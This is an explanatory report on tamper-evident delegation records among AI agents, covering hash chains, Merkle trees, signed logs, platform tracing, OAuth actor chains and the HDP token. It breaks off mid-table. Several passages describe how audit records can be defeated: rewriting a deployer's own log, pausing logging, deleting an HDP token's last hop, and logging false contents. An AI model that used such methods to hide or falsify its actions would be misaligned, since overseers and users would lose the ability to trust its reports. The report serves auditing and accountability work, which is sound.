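# Tamper-evident records of who delegated what to whom among AI agents

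## What a delegation record is and how tampering is detected

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling other software. It can also pass parts of a task to other agents. A delegation record is a stored statement of who gave the task, who took it, what authority went with it, what limits applied and when the hand-off happened. A record is tamper-evident if a later change to it, though still possible, leaves a mismatch that a checker can find.

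*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. It gives the everyday example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket, wants a refund, and cannot tell whose agent went wrong.

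Perhaps the user's own agent dropped the word "cheap" when it wrote to the agency, in which case the agency and the airline sold what the message asked for. Perhaps the agency's agent received the word but didn't pass it on, or the airline's agent received it and ignored it. The ticket looks the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the original wording and limits of each hand-off, and some assurance that nobody has changed them since. Each firm probably has its own log, and each has a reason to favour a version that blames another firm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. In the flight case there may be no such operator, since each firm coordinates only its own part.

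Longer chains make the problem worse. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on handing tasks among agents and people, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that a user cannot reasonably audit a delegatee many steps down the chain. They warn of an "accountability vacuum" between the original intent and the final act. They therefore call for "immutable provenance", so that an auditor can see "who delegated what to whom" even after an unintended outcome.

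The same passage proposes a liability firebreak, a point agreed in advance by contract. There, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens downstream, in effect insuring the user against other agents' failures, or stop and ask the human principal (the person on whose behalf the task is done) for fresh authority. The paper recommends stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo. Buying a non-cancellable ticket would be one such action.

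A firebreak at the booking agency would simplify the refund, because the agency would pay it. But there would still have to be evidence that the agency had accepted the liability, since it could deny having done so. Evidence is also needed under the paper's ordinary rule. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A holds B liable under their agreement, and B then seeks recourse from C. To seek recourse from the airline, the agency would have to prove what it told the airline.

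### The contents of a record

Kühlewind and Birkholz include a sample delegation record, whose field names they describe as placeholders. The right-hand column below fills in those fields with invented values for the agency's hand-off to the airline.

| Field | What it holds | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | Identifier of this hand-off | handoff-3 |
| trace_id | Identifier common to all records of one job | trip-77 |
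| parent_id | The event that led to this one | handoff-2 |
| timestamp | Time of the hand-off | 14 May, 10:01 |
| delegator | Party that hands over the task | The agency's agent |
| delegatee | Party that receives it | The airline's agent |
| scope | Authority granted | Book one seat |
| constraints | Limits on that authority | Economy, under €150, until 10:30 |

In the original sample, one agent lets another send email for 29 minutes, and the expiry time is the only constraint. The sample has no field for the principal or for a written description of the task. To find the user's actual request, an auditor has to follow parent_id back to an earlier event, and from there to a separate record of the conversation. The auditor needs that record here because the dispute is about the word "cheap", which a scope such as "book one seat" omits.

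*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reviews compliance guidance with a longer list of fields, which also includes the human authoriser, the data the agent accessed, how sensitive they were, and the outcome of any policy check. Under this guidance, software should write the record when the event occurs, not reconstruct it after the whole job is over.

If every hand-off is recorded, an auditor can check authority by comparing each record with the one before it. Tomašev and colleagues hold that an agent should pass on only the part of its permissions that the sub-task needs, so the scope in each record should fit within the scope of the previous one. The first record that does not fit shows where someone handed over more permissions than they had.

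A delegation record shows who delegated what to whom, but it doesn't grant access as an access token does. A program presents a token to a service, which then lets the program do what the token allows. The sample token in Kühlewind and Birkholz lets an agent write to a calendar only until 11:00. A delegation record can't be used to book a seat, for example, but it has to be kept after the token expires because people ask for refunds later.

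Traces are more similar to delegation records. When a request passes through many services, engineers attach the same identifier to every log line about it so that they can follow the request and find the step that failed. The fields trace_id and parent_id in the sample record serve the same purpose. But Kühlewind and Birkholz consider the W3C's trace context, the common web format for this, insufficient unless it is extended with identity, delegation and the state of authorisation. An engineer's trace could show that the agency's agent called the airline's agent at 10:01 and got a reply, but not whether the agency had authority to spend the user's money on business class, which engineers rarely need to know for debugging.

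### Hashes, signatures and a chain of three records

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, require that the function be easy to compute and that finding two different inputs with the same output be computationally infeasible. If someone changes "economy" to "any class" in a record, the record's hash changes. A person who kept only the original hash can check a copy of the record years later by hashing the copy and comparing the two strings.

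The signer computes a digital signature from the record's hash and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. For an agent, the key holder is the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent.

A signature stops other people from altering the record, but the signer can still throw the record away and sign a second version, whose signature verifies equally well.

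A hash chain closes part of this gap by putting the hash of each record inside the next one. Take the flight again, and write H for the hash function:

- **Record 1** is the user's instruction to the user's own agent. The user signs it. Its hash is h₁ = H(record 1).
- **Record 2** is the hand-off from the user's agent to the agency's agent, and it contains h₁. The deployer of the user's agent signs it. Its hash is h₂ = H(record 2).
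- **Record 3** is the hand-off from the agency's agent to the airline's agent, and it contains h₂. The agency signs it. Its hash is h₃ = H(record 3).

Suppose that the user's agent really did drop the price limit, so that record 2 reads "any fare". After the complaint, its deployer edits record 2 to read "under €150" and signs the new version. A checker now goes through the chain:

1. The checker hashes record 1 and gets h₁, which matches the value inside record 2.
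2. The checker verifies the signature on the edited record 2. It passes, because the deployer used its real key.
3. The checker hashes the edited record 2 and gets a new value. Record 3 still contains the old h₂, so the two do not match.

The deployer would also have to change record 3, which requires the agency's key. If a single firm held every record and every key, it could rewrite record 2, put the new hash into record 3, sign everything again and produce a valid chain. Only someone who had kept the original h₃ would notice. A chain is useful in practice because an outsider needs to keep only that one short string to detect tampering, however many records the chain has.

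Haber and Stornetta devised this linking to date documents. They wanted a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose sewn-in, numbered pages make it hard to insert an entry later, because digital files can be changed without leaving a trace. Their time-stamping service receives only a document's hash, so the contents stay private. It returns a signed certificate with a sequence number, the time, the client's number, the hash, and linking data from the previous certificate. The client also learns who came next in the sequence.

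A dishonest service cannot postdate a document, because the certificate must include data from requests that have not yet arrived. It also cannot backdate a document to last month, because other clients already hold that month's certificates. Haber and Stornetta concede that the service could still fabricate a series of certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. Publishing a hash widely makes that harder. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used the scheme since 1995, and includes 2018 photographs of its then-current hash in the New York Times.

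Later in the same decade, Schneier and Kelsey applied the idea to audit logs in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*; a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, followed in 1999. They were concerned about an intruder who takes over the machine that keeps the log. The machine starts with a secret key, which a trusted computer elsewhere also holds. For each entry, the machine extends a hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code, a value nobody can produce without that key. It then replaces the key with a hash of the key and destroys the old one. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds a key that works only for later entries. The trusted computer can derive all the keys from the first one and check every code.

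An attacker who seizes an agent's server at noon cannot rewrite the morning's delegation records without being detected. The attacker can still delete them, and the trusted computer will discover the gap only when the server next contacts it. The scheme also assumes that the server destroyed its old keys, but a deployer that plans to falsify its own log can keep copies from the first day.

### A tree of eight records

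Proving a single record in a chain can take many steps, because the verifier has to follow the chain from that record to a hash they already trust. If a trusted hash comes only once in every N records, this can take N steps. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, cut this to about log₂ N steps by arranging the hashes in a tree. They credit Ralph Merkle, who had used such trees in 1980 for a directory of public keys, and the structure is now called a Merkle tree.

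For eight records, the log's operator hashes each one to get H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value, the root, is left:

```
                       root
                 /              \
           H1234                  H5678
          /     \                /     \
       H12       H34          H56       H78
       /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
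     H1    H2  H3    H4     H5    H6  H7    H8
```

The user holds record 3 and wants to show that it belongs to the log. The verifier already has the root, perhaps from a newspaper. The operator supplies three hashes, H4, H12 and H5678, and states whether each one goes on the left or the right. The verifier then does the following:

1. Hash record 3 to get H3.
2. Join H3 and H4, and hash the result to get H34.
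3. Join H12 and H34, and hash the result to get H1234.
4. Join H1234 and H5678, hash the result, and compare it with the root.

If the values agree, record 3 was among the eight when the operator computed the root. The three hashes form an inclusion proof. If anyone had changed a character of record 3, H3 would differ, and so would every value above it. A forger could get the altered record past the check only by finding two inputs with the same hash, which the hash function is designed to make infeasible.

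The saving grows with the log. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 80 million records needs about 27 hashes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a log of that size and got a 3 KB proof, where a plain hash chain might need 800 MB to show the same thing.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a protocol for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, puts one marker byte in front of a record before hashing it and a different one in front of a pair of hashes. Without the markers, a cheat could join H1 and H2 and present the result as a record in the log. The protocol's trees also do not have to be full. In its seven-record example, proving the first record takes three hashes and proving the last takes two.

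An inclusion proof discloses little. The verifier reads record 3 and sees the rest only as hashes, so the user can press a claim without exposing the agency's other customers. (The protection is weaker for short, predictable records, because a curious verifier can guess the contents of record 4, hash the guess and compare it with H4.)

Even with trees available, Bayer and colleagues recommend linking entries in a chain where their exact sequence matters, as it does in a laboratory notebook. It surely matters in a series of hand-offs too. They imagine a company that chains its own accounting records and periodically sends the latest hash to an outside service, which builds trees from the hashes of many companies.

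### Unaltered, complete and true

The phrase "immutable provenance" conflates three properties, and a delegation record can have any one of them without the others. Integrity means that nobody has altered the record since it was made. Completeness means that every hand-off that should have been recorded was recorded. Truth means that the hand-off happened as the record describes it.

Signatures, chains and trees address only integrity, and they reveal tampering only when somebody checks them. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be dishonest from the start, and they rely on outside auditors who regularly demand proofs from the operator. At least one auditor must be incorruptible. If the operator knows that nobody will audit an entry, it can tamper with that entry unnoticed.

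These tools can't prove that a log is complete. They can reveal that an entry was deleted, but an event that was never logged leaves no hash whose absence they could detect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents that publishes its hashes on a blockchain, and it lists completeness as a non-goal. The design protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that all of them do. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of this limit. If a firm leaves a forbidden action out of its log, the omission doesn't change the entries that the firm signed or the hash that an outsider stored, so both still verify.

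The same paper cites an experiment that planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log outside the harness flagged all 28. The test was small, but the hash chain's failure is expected because a chain only reveals changes made after the harness writes an entry. The outside log's result is less certain to hold in other systems, because it depends on how much of the agent's activity the log can observe, and that share could be lower elsewhere.

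In the flight case, one authentic record of the agency granting authority it never had is enough to contradict its claim that it behaved properly, provided that the list of what it was allowed to do is complete. A log from the agency that shows no violations is weaker evidence for the claim than such a record is against it. For comparably strong support, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires independent records that would have shown a violation had there been one.

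Records can be missing from a log even when no one has tampered with it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* found that when two processes wrote to its log at once, 9.66% of the records were lost without an error message. With eight processes, the loss reached 31.32%. Agents that delegate in parallel could easily cause such simultaneous writes, and a chain built over the surviving records would still verify. Even when no records are lost, the software may never have captured the hand-offs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) tested a logging layer that signs and chains its records, which earns the paper's highest grade for integrity. The layer identified the program that directly carried out an action, but only part of the delegation chain above it.

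Truth is the hardest of the three. Linking establishes a record's place in the sequence, and therefore roughly when it was created, without relying on the writer's honesty. It does not show that the record's contents are true. Schneier and Kelsey observe that once an attacker controls a machine, it will write whatever the attacker wants to the log. Kelsey repeated the caveat in a message that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), saying that the method fails unless the machine is honest when it makes each entry.

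The booking agency's software could ask the airline for business class and immediately record that it asked for economy. If the agency signs that record, chains it and puts it in a tree whose root is published in the newspaper, the record will pass every check in this section. The airline's own record of the request it received could expose the lie, if the airline kept one and is willing to share it.

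## What agent platforms record today

If the user complained about the business-class ticket, each firm would probably first check the log its agent platform already keeps. Platforms build these logs for engineers who want to know why a job failed or what it cost. The logs generally record which agent called which, but seldom what authority the calling agent delegated. The firm that runs the agent can often delete the logs.

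### OpenAI's agent sessions

OpenAI sells a service in which a main agent creates subagents, gives each one a task and combines their results. This work happens inside a session, which a developer can follow live as a stream of events. When the main agent delegates, an auditor can identify both the delegator and the delegatee, because one event gives the new subagent's ID and an item with the type create_subagent_call gives the ID of the agent that asked for it.

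OpenAI's stream may not record the task one agent gave another. Items about coordination can omit the text of the message, and the stream doesn't include a full transcript of what the agents wrote to each other. If the main agent left out the word "cheap" when it briefed a subagent, the subagent's saved history might contain the brief, but OpenAI provides text between agents only "when available".

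The stream also has no record of narrower authority for subagents, because they inherit the main agent's outside tools, the credentials for those tools and the list of tools the main agent may use. Tomašev and colleagues would pass on only what the sub-task needs, but here a subagent that only has to read release notes gets the same credentials as the main agent. An outside service that receives those credentials probably can't tell which of the two is calling.

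A session's records show which agent ran each command. Each command belongs to a turn (one cycle of work), and the turn has a subagent_id, which is empty if the main agent ran the command. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* adds that the interface doesn't report whether it cut off a command's output.

After a turn ends, the service also builds a trace, a timeline of the steps in that turn. OpenAI's *Tracing* works through a recorded example that lasted 97 seconds. A root agent created two subagents, one of which ran a command while the other fetched two documents. The trace lists 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, each under the agent that made it, with its duration and outcome. This is enough for an engineer to work out why the job took 97 seconds, but the guide lists no field for the user's identity or for what authorized the second subagent to read those documents.

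OpenAI advises developers to store each session's ID with their own application's data, so the deployer's customer database is normally what links a session to a person. Anyone tracing a hand-off to its principal needs both the trace and that database, and the deployer controls access to both.

The customer also controls how long the session exists, because OpenAI keeps its stored state until the customer deletes it. A developer can remove the session from the interface with a single call, though OpenAI notes that the physical clean-up may take longer. OpenAI keeps separate logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days by default. These can contain prompts and responses, but OpenAI keeps them to enforce its own policies, and a user with a disputed ticket has no obvious way to access them.

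Developers can export the traces as JSON once their organisation has enabled this. The tracing guide doesn't mention a signature or hash on the exported file, so a deployer could change "any class" to "economy" in a text editor and a reader would have nothing to check the file against. OpenAI might still hold the original if the deployer hasn't deleted the session.

Developers who run agents in their own programs can use a separate software library, the Agents SDK. According to OpenAI's *Tracing* guide, the library traces hand-offs by default, and developers can switch this off in three ways, one of which applies to a single run. A deployer could therefore leave one job out and trace all the others. Organisations under a zero-retention agreement, which stops OpenAI from storing their content, can't use this tracing.

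### AWS and its signed hourly digests

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also uses its older audit service, CloudTrail, for its agent products, including AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to tools. According to AWS's *Log Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway API calls with CloudTrail*, CloudTrail records every call to the Gateway, including who made it and when. For changes to the Gateway's set-up, it also records whether the request came from a user, a role with temporary credentials or another AWS service.

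If an agent handed work to another through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, CloudTrail would record the event but not the wording of the task. AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* explains that CloudTrail redacts the contents of requests and responses in data events, the category for everyday use of the Gateway. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means the log could show that a call was made to the airline at 10:01 but not whether the call asked for economy.

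CloudTrail offers signatures, which OpenAI's guide doesn't mention. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains that when a customer turns on integrity validation, CloudTrail delivers digest files to the customer's storage and signs each one with an RSA key. Each digest contains hashes of one hour's log files and, as AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* shows, the hash and signature of the previous digest. The digests form a hash chain like the one in the previous section, with one important difference: AWS holds the signing key and the customer holds the files.

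If the booking agency edits Tuesday's 10:00 log file, the file's hash no longer matches the digest for that hour. The agency could write a new digest, but it couldn't sign it as AWS. If it deleted both the log file and the digest, the 11:00 digest would still refer to the missing one. AWS delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity, so inactivity can't explain a missing digest.

More simply, the agency could stop logging before the call it wants to hide and restart it afterwards. The first digest after a restart leaves the fields for the previous digest's details empty, so an auditor would see that the chain broke, and roughly when, but not what the agency did while logging was off. Someone also has to turn validation on. AWS's sample set-up for Gateway data events does this, but a developer may not copy it.

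Other vendors have made less progress. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a trial feature that exports one session per request from Agentforce, the company's agent product. An auditor examining an hour of activity would need a list of the sessions and would have to request each one separately. During the trial, anyone with standard Agentforce access can make these requests, which is a broad group to allow if the sessions contain customers' conversations.

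### A common format for traces

The export formats of OpenAI and Salesforce come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names for the data in traces so that one tool can read logs from many platforms. A trace consists of spans, each of which describes one step. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a span called invoke_agent for the step in which one agent invokes another.

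Only the operation name and the model provider's name are always required in that span. OpenTelemetry acknowledges that even the provider's name may be wrong, since the software fills it in based on the information it has. The software records the agent's name, ID and version when they are available. It records chat messages only if the deployer chooses to include them, so an installation with default settings omits the text of the task. Under the conventions, software should also supply certain fields at the start of a span to help with sampling decisions. Sampling keeps some traces and discards the rest, which is sensible for an engineer with millions of similar requests but may discard the trace needed to settle a dispute.

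Honeycomb, which sells software for reading traces, tells developers that only the calling agent should write the invoke_agent span, which records the hand-off. In the flight case, the agency's agent would record its request to the airline, and the airline's spans would begin with its own work on that request. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.41 of the conventions separates calls to remote agents from calls inside one program, which at least helps an auditor find where work may have left the company.

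The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions still have no field for the principal or for the authority the principal gave, as the AI company TinyFish points out in its newsletter. The existing fields show a developer which software ran, but an auditor wants to know who authorised it, under what constraints, and whether the constraints held. The conventions are unfinished, so a later version could add such fields. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

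OpenTelemetry defines the format of a trace, but how long the trace is kept depends on the product that stores it. Grafana, one such product, keeps agent conversations for 30 days by default, so the record would be gone if a traveller complained six weeks after booking. Grafana also has optional features that use a second model to grade the agent's work. They send that model the content to be graded, which can include messages, prompts and tool calls, so one more company may have a copy of the user's request.

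A shared identifier, which a program generates at the start of a job, links the steps in a trace. Every program that receives the identifier can read, copy or replace it, so it does not prove that the steps belong together.

If the flight booking has the identifier trip-77, the agency's software could book a hotel that nobody asked for and write trip-77 on the record, and the hotel would appear in the trace as part of the user's trip. The airline's software could start a new identifier when the agency calls, and its work would drop out of the trace. Neither program needs permission to do this, so the identifier isn't evidence that anyone authorized the work. It also isn't evidence that the record is unaltered, since someone can rewrite the text beside trip-77 without changing the identifier.

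The table sets the three side by side.

| | OpenAI sessions | AWS Gateway events in CloudTrail | OpenTelemetry invoke_agent span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegator | ID of the agent that asked for a subagent | Identity that made the request | The agent that wrote the span |
| Delegatee | ID of the new subagent | The Gateway, with contents redacted | Name and ID, when available |
| Wording of the task | Sometimes | Redacted in data events | Only if the deployer opts in |
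| Authority passed on | No field; subagents inherit credentials | No scope for each hand-off | No field |
| How long it lasts | Until the customer deletes it | As long as the customer keeps the files | Depends on the storage product |
| Signature | None mentioned | AWS signs hourly digests, if the customer turns this on | None |

### The chain inside an access token

A separate access token usually carries the authority. Most large online services use OAuth 2.0 for these tokens, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorization server, often run by the company that handles the login, issues the tokens.

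IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, lets a program swap one token for another that suits the next service. The new token can name the programs that the request has passed through. Imagine that the user's main agent wants to know which days are free before it looks for flights, and gives this small job to a subagent:

1. The user lets the main agent read the calendar, and the authorization server issues a token that names the user as the subject and the main agent as the actor.
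2. The main agent hands the job and the token to the subagent.
3. The subagent sends the server that token, together with a second one that identifies the subagent itself, and asks for a token that the calendar will accept.
4. The server issues the new token and signs it, and the subagent presents it to the calendar.

The contents of the new token would look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
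  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
  "sub": "user@example.com",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1778752860,
  "act": {
    "sub": "calendar-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "main-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines name the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. "Sub", the subject, is the user, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The "act" entry, short for actor, names the program that is acting now, and the second "act" inside it names the program that acted before. Each further hand-off adds another level of nesting, with the earliest actor always innermost.

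The authorization server signs the whole token, so neither agent can edit the list without invalidating the signature. But neither agent signs its own hand-off, so the token contains only the server's account of what happened, with no statement from the main agent to check it against.

The account could be wrong. If the subagent got hold of a token that the main agent had meant for someone else, a careless server might check only that both tokens were valid, then issue a signed record of a hand-off that never took place. The standard lets a token include a "may_act" entry that names who is allowed to act for the user, and a server that checks this entry could refuse the swap. The check is optional, so an auditor would have to find out whether a given server does it.

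Earlier actors also have no influence on access. A service that receives the token "MUST only consider" the main entries and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". Even if the calendar's owner had banned the main agent, the calendar service would still have to base its decision on the user, the scope and the subagent. An error in the older entries therefore causes no trouble when the subagent uses the token, and nobody has much reason to notice it until there is a dispute.

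The gaps are larger for an auditor. The nested entries only identify the actors, and the standard rules out putting an expiry time or similar data inside them. So the token shows the subagent's final scope but not the main agent's, and an auditor needs both to check that the scope never grew. The token also omits the text of the task.

The chain can also be absent from a valid token. The standard allows impersonation, in which a program requests a new token without identifying itself as an actor. In the IETF's worked example, the new token names only the user, so the request appears to the receiving service to come directly from the user.

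A full chain reduces privacy because every service that receives the token can see which agents worked for the user. The IETF recommends putting as little data as possible into tokens and suggests using a pseudonym for the user in some cases. An investigator would then need someone who can match the pseudonym to a person.

### After expiry, and where there is no token

Access tokens don't last long. The examples in the IETF's standard expire after 60 seconds and after an hour. An expired token no longer grants access, but it can still be good evidence because its signature still verifies. However, programs have no operational reason to keep expired tokens. If nobody saved the token, its nested list of actors is lost unless a log copied the list first. AWS's Gateway events include claims from the caller's token, so a customer who logged those events might recover part of a delegation chain.

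Many hops never have such a token. A program may instead identify itself with an API key (a long password that a service gives to a developer) or with the cookie that a website leaves in a browser after login. Neither lists the actors, so the service's log shows who owns the key or account, but not which agent used it.

In a reply on an IETF mailing list to the audit proposal by Kühlewind and Birkholz, Sweeney (2026) describes an agent that shops for a consumer on sites such as eBay and StockX, where a session cookie may be the agent's only means of access. The shop doesn't see that the consumer delegated anything. He argues that proof of the delegation has to outlast the session, even when the shop has no authorization server. Sweeney is building a product to address this problem, so he has an interest in presenting it as serious, but it is easy to confirm that a cookie has no field for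 an agent.

An agent can hold a valid delegation token and act without using it. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) discusses agents that also have access to the principal's own credentials or to a session that is still open. Such an agent may have carried out a disputed action through the open session, even if its token is genuine and correctly scoped. The token therefore proves that a delegation existed, but not that the agent acted under it. Reece adds that if an agent acts with the principal's own credentials, no document can establish that someone other than the agent approved an action.

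This is a serious problem with treating tokens as delegation records, and better cryptography doesn't solve it. Either the deployer has to keep other credentials away from the agent, or the service has to refuse them when an agent is calling, which requires it to recognise agents. Ordinary practice is far from the first option, since OpenAI's subagents, for example, inherit credentials.

### Proposals to strengthen the chain

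Several groups want to repair the token chain instead of replacing it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard for logging in. The design uses a token that identifies the user, a token that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both and sets out what the agent may do. A log that kept all three would show the principal, the delegatee and the limits together, which none of the logs above does. The design is a research proposal, not a standard.

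Transaction tokens protect a request as it moves between programs inside one organisation. When the request arrives, an internal service replaces the outside token with a short-lived signed one that carries the user's identity and the details of the request. This stops a program along the way from changing the user's identity undetected. Transaction tokens could protect the request inside the booking agency, but not on its way to the airline.

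The actor-chain draft addresses the weakness of the "act" entry. In its first version, submitted in February 2026, Prasad and colleagues criticized the existing standard for offering no cryptographic proof of the path a request took, and proposed replacing the nested entries with a tamper-evident, ordered list. The June 2026 version, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), defines six variants. Their names distinguish declared chains from verified ones, and chains that disclose every actor from those that disclose a subset. A company could then, in principle, prove that a chain is valid without telling each service who all its suppliers are.

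*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a more modest change. It keeps the "act" entry but tries to standardize its format across token types, including transaction tokens, and to label what type of party each actor is. This would help an auditor read chains from several companies, though the entries could still be false.

None of these proposals is settled. The actor-chain draft moved from one IETF group to another between April and June. The June version, by authors from Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka, expires on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it. McGuinness's draft expires on 1 November. Both are individual proposals, which anyone can submit. Transaction tokens are further along because the IETF's OAuth group has adopted them, but McGuinness's April list of token formats still listed no RFC number for them, which a finished specification would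 have.

Reece's August 2026 draft lists what a good mechanism would have to do, but doesn't propose one. The mechanism would let a service check that no agent in the chain had more authority than the one before, and that nobody along the way had changed the principal. The service could check this without contacting the company where the chain began, partly because that company would otherwise learn each time its user's agent did something. Each organisation would keep its own tamper-evident records, which an investigator could join up afterwards. Reece finds no widely deployed mechanism that meets even the verification requirements between organisations.

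### How many organisations can trace a hand-off

Figures on actual use are scarce. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, which sells identity software, surveyed IT and security professionals. Of the respondents, 28% said they could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Strata sponsored the survey and benefits from a low figure. But the respondents were assessing their own systems, and some may have counted a session ID in a customer database as a trace, even though it leads to a human only until someone deletes the session. An audit of the same organisations might well have produced a smaller figure.

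The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue compiled from public documentation and correspondence with developers, found that one of 30 agents signed its requests. A signature lets a website confirm which company's agent is calling, but it doesn't identify the user or the task, so it provides only part of a delegation record. The count may have risen since 2025.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources, selected from about 180, with coverage up to mid-2026. They looked for deployments in which every important action can be traced to a person, stays within what that person delegated, and can be challenged afterwards. Few of the documented deployments did all of this reliably from end to end, though the review gives no percentage. It also can't include systems that nobody has written about, and a bank with excellent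 internal records would have little reason to publish them.

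## The Human Delegation Provenance token

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) puts the wording of a task, the authority behind it and the record of who acted for whom into one token that travels with the job. The token starts with a statement of what a person authorised, and each agent that handles the job is supposed to add an entry. Access tokens can list who acted for whom but leave out the wording of the task, while the traces that sometimes keep the wording have no field for authority.

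*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) set out the token's design in March for Helixar, a New Zealand company. The current specification, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), is the fourth version of a draft for the IETF, dated 6 October 2026. The token's structure hasn't changed since March, but Dalugoda has withdrawn several claims about what it can do.

### Six fields and their signatures

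An HDP token has six top-level fields. After two hops (Dalugoda's word for recorded hand-offs), the token for the flight might look like this, with shortened identifiers and signatures:

```
{
  "hdp": "0.1",
  "header": {
    "token_id": "9b1d...",
    "issued_at": 1778752800000,
    "expires_at": 1778754600000,
    "session_id": "trip-77",
    "version": "0.1"
  },
  "principal": { "id": "traveller-482", "id_type": "opaque" },
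  "scope": {
    "intent": "Book me a cheap flight, economy, under €150.",
    "authorized_tools": ["flight_booking"],
    "data_classification": "confidential",
    "network_egress": true,
    "persistence": true
  },
  "chain": [
    {
      "seq": 1,
      "agent_id": "user-agent",
      "agent_type": "orchestrator",
      "timestamp": 1778752820000,
      "action_summary": "Ask the agency for a cheap economy seat under €150.",
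      "parent_hop": 0,
      "hop_signature": "sig-1"
    },
    {
      "seq": 2,
      "agent_id": "agency-agent",
      "agent_type": "sub-agent",
      "timestamp": 1778752860000,
      "action_summary": "Ask the airline for one seat, any class.",
      "parent_hop": 1,
      "hop_signature": "sig-2"
    }
  ],
  "signature": { "kid": "travel-app-key-1", "alg": "Ed25519", "value": "root-sig" }
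}
```

The "hdp" field gives the version of the format. The header identifies the token and the session in which the user made the request, and gives the period the token covers, here 10:00 to 10:30. The principal field identifies the user by a code that means nothing to outsiders. The scope holds the request and its limits, the chain holds the hops, and the last field holds the root signature and the name of the key that made it.

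Dalugoda recommends writing the request in the user's own words, which keeps the word "cheap". The scope has no field for a price or a cabin class, so those limits have to go in the same sentence.

The issuer, which creates the token on the user's behalf, computes the root signature before any agent adds a hop. It writes the first four fields and an empty chain in a fixed layout, so that any two programs produce identical bytes, and signs the result. A checker can recreate those bytes by emptying the chain.

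In the flight case, the issuer would probably be the company that runs the user's agent. The root signature would then prove what that company recorded as the request. If the company wrote "any fare", the user would have no signature of their own to show they had asked for something else.

Each hop names the agent that adds it and summarises how that agent read the task. The delegatee has no separate field, so an auditor learns who it is from the next hop. In the token above, only the wording of hop 2 shows that the agency turned to the airline.

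The signature on a hop covers the root signature, all earlier hops with their signatures, and the new hop without one:

```
hop 1:  [root signature, hop 1 unsigned]
hop 2:  [root signature, hop 1 signed, hop 2 unsigned]
hop n:  [root signature, hop 1 signed, ..., hop n-1 signed, hop n unsigned]
```

The hops therefore depend on each other like the records in a hash chain. If the agency edits hop 1 to read "any class", so that the blame falls on the user's agent, both hop signatures fail, and the agency can't replace them without the issuer's key. Inserting or reordering hops has the same effect.

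### Removing the last hop

In the March paper, Dalugoda claimed that removing any hop makes verification fail for that hop and all later ones. But when someone removes the last hop, there are no later ones to fail. If the agency simply deletes hop 2, which it can do in a text editor, a checker who follows the paper's seven steps gets these results:

| Step in the March paper | Result for the shortened token | October draft |
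|---|---|---|
| 1. The version is a known one | Passes | Kept |
| 2. The token hasn't expired | Passes until 10:30, like the full token | Removed |
| 3. The root signature is valid | Passes, because it covers an empty chain | Kept |
| 4. The hop numbers have no gaps or duplicates | Passes, because hop 1 alone leaves no gap | Kept, with added checks on times and parent hops |
| 5. Every hop signature is valid | Passes, because the first never covered hop 2 | Kept |
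| 6. The chain is within any maximum length | Passes, because the chain got shorter | Kept |
| 7. The session matches the current one | Passes, because the header is the same | Removed |

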